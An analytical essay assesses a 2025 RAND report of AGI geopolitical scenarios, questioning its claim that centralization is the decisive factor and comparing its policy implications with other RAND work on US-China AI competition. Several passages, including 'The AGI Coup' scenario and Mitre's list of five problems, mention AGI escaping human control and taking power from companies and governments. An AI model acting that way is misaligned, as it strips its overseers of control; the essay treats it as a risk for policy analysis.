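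No published critique that raises these points has turned up. The available coverage mostly summarizes the report, and RAND's own summary repeats the report's labels for the scenarios. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a newsletter reposted by geopolitic.ro (2025), presents Cold War 2 as a future that could empower America's rivals and The Corked Bottle as one in which the world halts AGI development. The newsletter does not mention that Cold War 2 ends in a draw or that The Corked Bottle ends in cheating.

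### Is centralization the most crucial factor?

In their conclusion, Pavel and colleagues call the degree of centralization "perhaps the most crucial factor in AGI development". They say in their summary that they designed the scenarios to demonstrate how centralization helps determine geopolitical outcomes. The table of scenarios cannot demonstrate this, because every end state appears at both levels of centralization. Knowing only that one actor leads doesn't rule out any of the four outcomes.

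Centralization might still change the odds. Suppose America gained in 70 percent of futures with one leader and in only 10 percent of those with many. Centralization would then matter a great deal, but the table would look the same, because it has one story in each cell and no probabilities. The table therefore neither supports the claim nor refutes it.

The stories also differ in more than the number of developers, as a comparison of their assumptions shows.

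| Scenario | Who leads | Cost of AGI | Is AGI under control? | Attack or defense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | United States and allies, among several developers | Not stated | Yes | Balanced |
| Cold War 2 | United States and China | High | Uncertain | Not stated |
| The Wild Frontier | Nobody | Low | Often not | Not stated |
| The Corked Bottle | United States and China | High, or technically hard | Uncertain | Not stated |
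| The New '90s | United States | High (implied) | Yes | Favors attack |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China, in adoption | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies, then AGI itself | High (implied) | No | Not stated |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | United States | High (implied) | Not stated | Not stated |

Isolating the effect of centralization would require two scenarios that differ in nothing else. The coalition scenario and The New '90s come closest, since America gains in both, but they also differ in the balance between attack and defense. In The New '90s, the government takes control because of that balance, so centralization is a result of the technology's character. Similarly, The Wild Frontier has many developers because development is cheap.

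Alignment is arguably at least as important as the number of developers. The New '90s and The AGI Coup are both in the row with one leader. If the American developers' systems in The New '90s were uncontrollable, the result would probably be something like The AGI Coup. Every government would lose, instead of the United States gaining, even though the number of developers was the same. The authors write that alignment "underlies all scenarios".

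It is also unclear what counts as centralized. Cold War 2 is in the row for many actors even though two countries dominate, and the AGI Coup is in the row for a single actor even though several companies are racing. The AGI Coup's placement makes sense only if the single actor is the coalition of AGI systems that exists at the end. Centralization would then be part of the outcome it is supposed to explain.

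Ke and colleagues can reasonably reply that they present the scenarios as illustrations and base their claim about centralization on their interviews. The interviews are evidence of what informed people believe. But the interviewees called centralization a critical "though not the sole" determinant, and they were commenting on the earlier drafts. None of them judged whether the final eight stories demonstrate the point. The interviews support calling centralization important, but they don't establish that it matters more than cost or alignment.

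CNAS approaches the outcome differently, arguing that building AGI does not automatically bring dominance because a state must still turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. It identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance of power between the United States and China: economic growth, control over the information environment, military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects. In its view, each could fail or work slowly, for instance if AGI cost more than other ways of doing the same job, so even the only state to build AGI could gain little.

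## What do the authors advise, and how does it compare with RAND's other work?

In the 2025 report, Ke and her co-authors write that they "do not offer specific policy recommendations" based on their scenarios' assumptions. Readers can easily miss this, because Pavel and colleagues close the report with three implications for policymakers that look much like recommendations:

1. Investment in American leadership in AI research, development and talent recruitment is a "foundational strategy" across several favorable scenarios.
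2. Resilient alliances with shared principles for governing AGI appear crucial in scenarios that protect American interests.
3. Robust safety and alignment protocols may be necessary whatever happens between states.

"Implications" is a fair name for these, since the authors attach no budgets, agencies or deadlines to any of them. They are most confident about the first and most hesitant about the third, which is surprising because they think alignment matters in every scenario.

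Behind the implications are six factors that, according to the authors, kept recurring in the scenarios and the interviews:

- **Centralization.** Concentrated development favors established powers with large resources. Dispersed development empowers more actors but increases the risk of proliferation.
- **Competition between the United States and China.** If cooperation fails, tensions rise and could lead to Cold War 2 or Mushroom Cloud Computing.
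- **Relations between governments and companies.** The interviewees consistently said that neither could govern AGI alone.
- **Capacity for international governance.** This depends on trust between major powers, a shared view of the threats, and institutions that can monitor compliance.
- **Alignment.** The difficulty of making AGI reliable creates serious risks even when the geopolitics go well.
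- **Economic and social disruption.** AGI may strengthen or weaken existing powers depending on how well societies cope with automation, manipulated information and lost jobs.

The authors' advice clearly addresses only three of the six factors. They recommend American leadership in response to competition with China, alliances in response to weak governance, and safety protocols in response to the alignment problem. They give no advice on centralization, which they consider perhaps the most crucial factor. They name some ways to influence it but do not say whether Washington should increase or reduce it, possibly because the United States gains in one scenario with many developers and in another with a single leader. They also give no advice on social disruption, although almost all the interviewees worried about it.

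### Do the scenarios support the implications?

The United States gains in only two scenarios, Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads and The New '90s, and it leads in AI in both, which supports the first implication. But it also leads in Mushroom Cloud Computing, one of the most dangerous scenarios, where its growing lead pushes China toward using force.

The authors do recognize this danger. Under Mushroom Cloud Computing, they write that policymakers will have to balance technological competition with strategic stability. Under Cold War 2, they suggest more openness about AGI development and "Track Two" diplomacy, in which nongovernmental experts from rival countries talk to each other. Neither idea reappears among the implications, though either would have tempered the advice to stay ahead.

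The second implication fits the coalition scenario well but not The New '90s, where the United States succeeds largely alone. It also doesn't fit The Corked Bottle, which requires a treaty with China that an alliance of democracies cannot provide. The authors cite the coalition scenario to show that governance depends on trust between major powers, but the trust in that scenario is only among the United States and its allies, who deny AGI to China and Russia.

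Safety protocols have the broadest support across the scenarios. Both favorable scenarios assume that AGI stays under control, and developers' haste or carelessness contributes to disaster in The Wild Frontier and The AGI Coup. Getting everyone to adopt the protocols is the harder problem. Reckless developers ignore them in The Wild Frontier, and cautious ones fall behind in The AGI Coup, so a protocol that only careful developers follow would prevent neither outcome. Alignment also helps whoever owns the system, and in Authoritarian Advantage a reliable AGI strengthens the regime.

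### How the advice changed after 2023

The 2023 paper gives much more advice. Pavel and colleagues put resilience first, arguing that strategies "aimed solely at denial will not work" and that governments should therefore limit the harm AI can do. They consider this most important in biosecurity, but also mention cybersecurity, protection of democratic institutions and emergency planning. Governments could build new capabilities for these tasks or expand existing agencies, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

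Their second recommendation is to look beyond traditional regulation. Governments could create public data sets for AI research, offer grants for socially beneficial uses, and set uniform rules on when developers are liable for harm. They could also require assessments of AI systems, or pay companies for more influence over how they use AI. The authors also list controls on the spread of certain highly capable models, an option somewhat at odds with their claim that regulation cannot contain AI.

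The third recommendation is to keep supporting innovation to preserve the American lead. The authors favor modest funding for universities because some experts expected the next breakthrough to come from smaller models with new designs rather than from the companies with the most compute. Finally, they advise governments to work with leading companies on forecasting tools, wargames and plans for unexpected catastrophes.

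The 2025 implications still include support for innovation, and they add alliances and alignment. Resilience now appears only as a description of alliances, and cooperation with companies is now treated as a factor, with no advice about it.

The largest change concerns whether the inputs to AI can be controlled. In 2023 the team wrote that AI "lacks obvious inputs that could be regulated and controlled", because companies large and small could obtain data and computing power. In 2025 the authors named export controls as a possible way to influence centralization, along with research funding and international governance.

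The authors do not explain this change, and the 2025 report does not cite the 2023 paper. The two positions are partly compatible, because a chip control could keep the number of developers small for several years and still fail to prevent harm later. The 2023 paper had warned only that hardware controls would not be enough "in the long run". But if computing power were widely available, a limit on chip sales could do little to centralize development. The 2025 report also concedes that control over key parts of the AI supply chain may not stop a determined rival.

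### RAND's other work on AGI

RAND now has a separate center on this subject. According to Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND launched the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023 to ask how the US government should respond to the possible emergence of AGI. In September 2025, two months after the scenario report, Perry World House and RAND still described the initiative as part of the Technology and Security Policy Center, which had produced that report. The initiative has since become RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, in the same Global and Emerging Risks division. It has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, business leaders and academics. Mitre and Predd describe the initiative as "fueled by debate and disagreement", so it is unsurprising that its authors give conflicting advice. None of that advice is an official RAND position.

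The initiative's best-known framework is a list of five problems that Jim Mitre, who directs the division, developed with Joel Predd. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented them to a US Senate subcommittee:

- AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves an enemy unable to retaliate.
- It might shift the balance of power more broadly, favoring countries that adopt it well.
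- It might teach nonexperts to make dangerous weapons.
- It might become an independent actor beyond human control.
- The race to build it might cause instability and even war.

All five problems have counterparts in the 2025 scenarios. For example, nonexperts with weapons correspond to The Wild Frontier, and uncontrolled AGI to The AGI Coup. But each scenario is a separate future, whereas a government could face all five problems at once. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), NSI's summary of remarks by Mitre, warns that progress on one problem could make another worse. For instance, keeping AGI secret to protect it from terrorists might convince China that Washington was building a wonder weapon. The three implications in the scenario report would benefit from the same warning, since trying to increase the American lead can undermine stability.

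Mitre also told the senators that national security officials need to understand the current technology, because companies, not the government, are developing it. He said military personnel should experiment with it, with enough compute and suitable networks, to find out where it could provide an advantage. He also advised the government to prepare plans for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. This advice is narrower and easier to act on than the advice in the 2025 report.

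Other RAND authors also want the government to know more. The 2025 report urges policymakers to watch for improvements in AI, but none of its three implications would help them do so. This is probably its clearest omission compared with the later work.

Several RAND publications also go further than the second implication by considering cooperation with China. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* examines whether each country should accelerate AGI development or hold back because of the risks. Another paper, summarized in a RAND newsletter, concludes that some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid outcomes neither wants, though only careful diplomacy could bring it about. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives,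 which requires enough stability among rival powers to build the necessary institutions.

### Should the United States aim to lead?

One of RAND's games shows why experts disagree about this. Gregory Smith, who co-wrote both of Ke's publications on AI, also co-wrote the report on the game, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). The report describes six runs, in which participants advised the president during a crisis. They first learned that China had started a $200 billion program to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support.

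The participants' advice depended on what they believed about being first. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a large advantage wanted an aggressive response, so fast that it would bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Participants also wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last. The exercise cannot show who was right, but it identifies the question that the 2025 scenario authors left open and on which the first implication depends.

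In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) tries to answer it with a model of two competing economies. The model tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Meanwhile, the economy that is behind can imitate the leader and make its own investments.

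Whether an initial lead grows or shrinks depends on whether feedback adds more to it than imitation removes. In a simplified example with invented numbers, one country starts with a 10-point lead. If feedback adds 10 percent to the gap each year and imitation removes 30 percent, the gap shrinks by a fifth each year and is about 3 points after five years. If feedback adds 40 percent and imitation removes 20 percent, the gap grows by a fifth each year and reaches about 25 points over the same period.

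Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions and found both patterns. Even without AI that rapidly improves itself, a lead could become permanent through experience and reinvestment. The follower gets far better results by acting while the gap is small, so Sytsma advises governments to watch the strength of the feedback as well as AI's latest achievements. These findings depend on the model's assumptions that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and that developers can deploy it reliably.

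The model gives the first implication some support, since a lead is extremely valuable if advantages compound. But it also helps explain Mushroom Cloud Computing, because compounding would make an American lead more alarming to Chinese leaders. If a follower's best chance comes early and they expected the gap to grow, they would have a reason to act before it did.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller argue that an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Their aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible. This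 advice is closer to the 2023 paper's emphasis on resilience than to anything in the 2025 implications.

In an essay for the Perry World House collection, Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack on AGI projects: protect the projects well enough that an attack would fail, threaten retaliation, or offer inducements such as transparency and shared technology. Retaliation is difficult when sabotage is hard to trace. Another contributor, James Fearon, argues that even a country with a huge AGI advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, a lead is worth less to the United States than supporters of a race hope, and China may be overestimating the threat from it. Mueller cautions that leaders may act on such fears anyway.

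The contributors also disagree about how fast the race to AGI should go. Sarah Kreps, who fears a long period of uncertainty before AGI, thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because competitors neglect safety and security to keep up. The implications in the 2025 paper include both leadership and safety protocols, but the paper doesn't address the conflict Brundage describes.

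In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, a more modest goal than leadership. Washington and Beijing would promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while the United States improved its intelligence gathering and made society more resilient. The essay responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect rivals to deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Mazarr thinks such threats would be unconvincing and destabilizing. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country can seize control.

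Sytsma's results weaken part of that argument. A lead can become permanent through slow accumulation, so gradual progress doesn't guarantee that rivals will stay close. Mazarr's advice still holds up reasonably well, since a country would keep a small gap from growing by continuing to invest.

In RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026), Mazarr argues that success with AI depends on a country's society as well as its technology, which is the more fundamental challenge to the first implication. In a RAND podcast, he points out that French scientists contributed to early industrial technology as much as British ones did, but Britain had more private capital, more networks of practical engineers and a society more open to entrepreneurs. Britain then spent decades on reforms, such as limits on child labor. Mazarr worries that AI could instead weaken a country's ambition if people let it think for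 them or feel that it has taken control of their lives.

Mazarr's recommendations, listed in a RAND newsletter, include building AI expertise in government, teaching AI skills throughout society, improving the information environment, reforming bureaucracies and supporting uses of AI that widen opportunity. These steps address the sixth factor in the scenario report, economic and social disruption, for which Ke's team offered no remedy. The historical comparison is suggestive, but one successful country is not enough to establish which of its qualities mattered most, and AI could change economies much faster than steam power did.

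The center that published the 2025 scenarios has also supported this broader view of competition. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* proposes a national strategy for a long contest over the spread of AI, instead of a sprint to AGI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests judging countries by their gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, a measure by which a country could reach AGI first and still lose.

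Some RAND researchers still defend technological leadership. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) want the United States to preserve its lead by supporting openly available models and adjusting export controls. These measures would help American technology spread abroad, but they would also bring the world closer to The Wild Frontier.

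The first implication fits the rest of this work more easily if leadership means good research, skilled people and wide adoption. The United States could invest in all three while sharing information with China and protecting itself against accidents. Leadership that means reaching AGI first and keeping rivals from catching up is much harder to defend, because it depends on an advantage that Ke and her co-authors were not sure existed.
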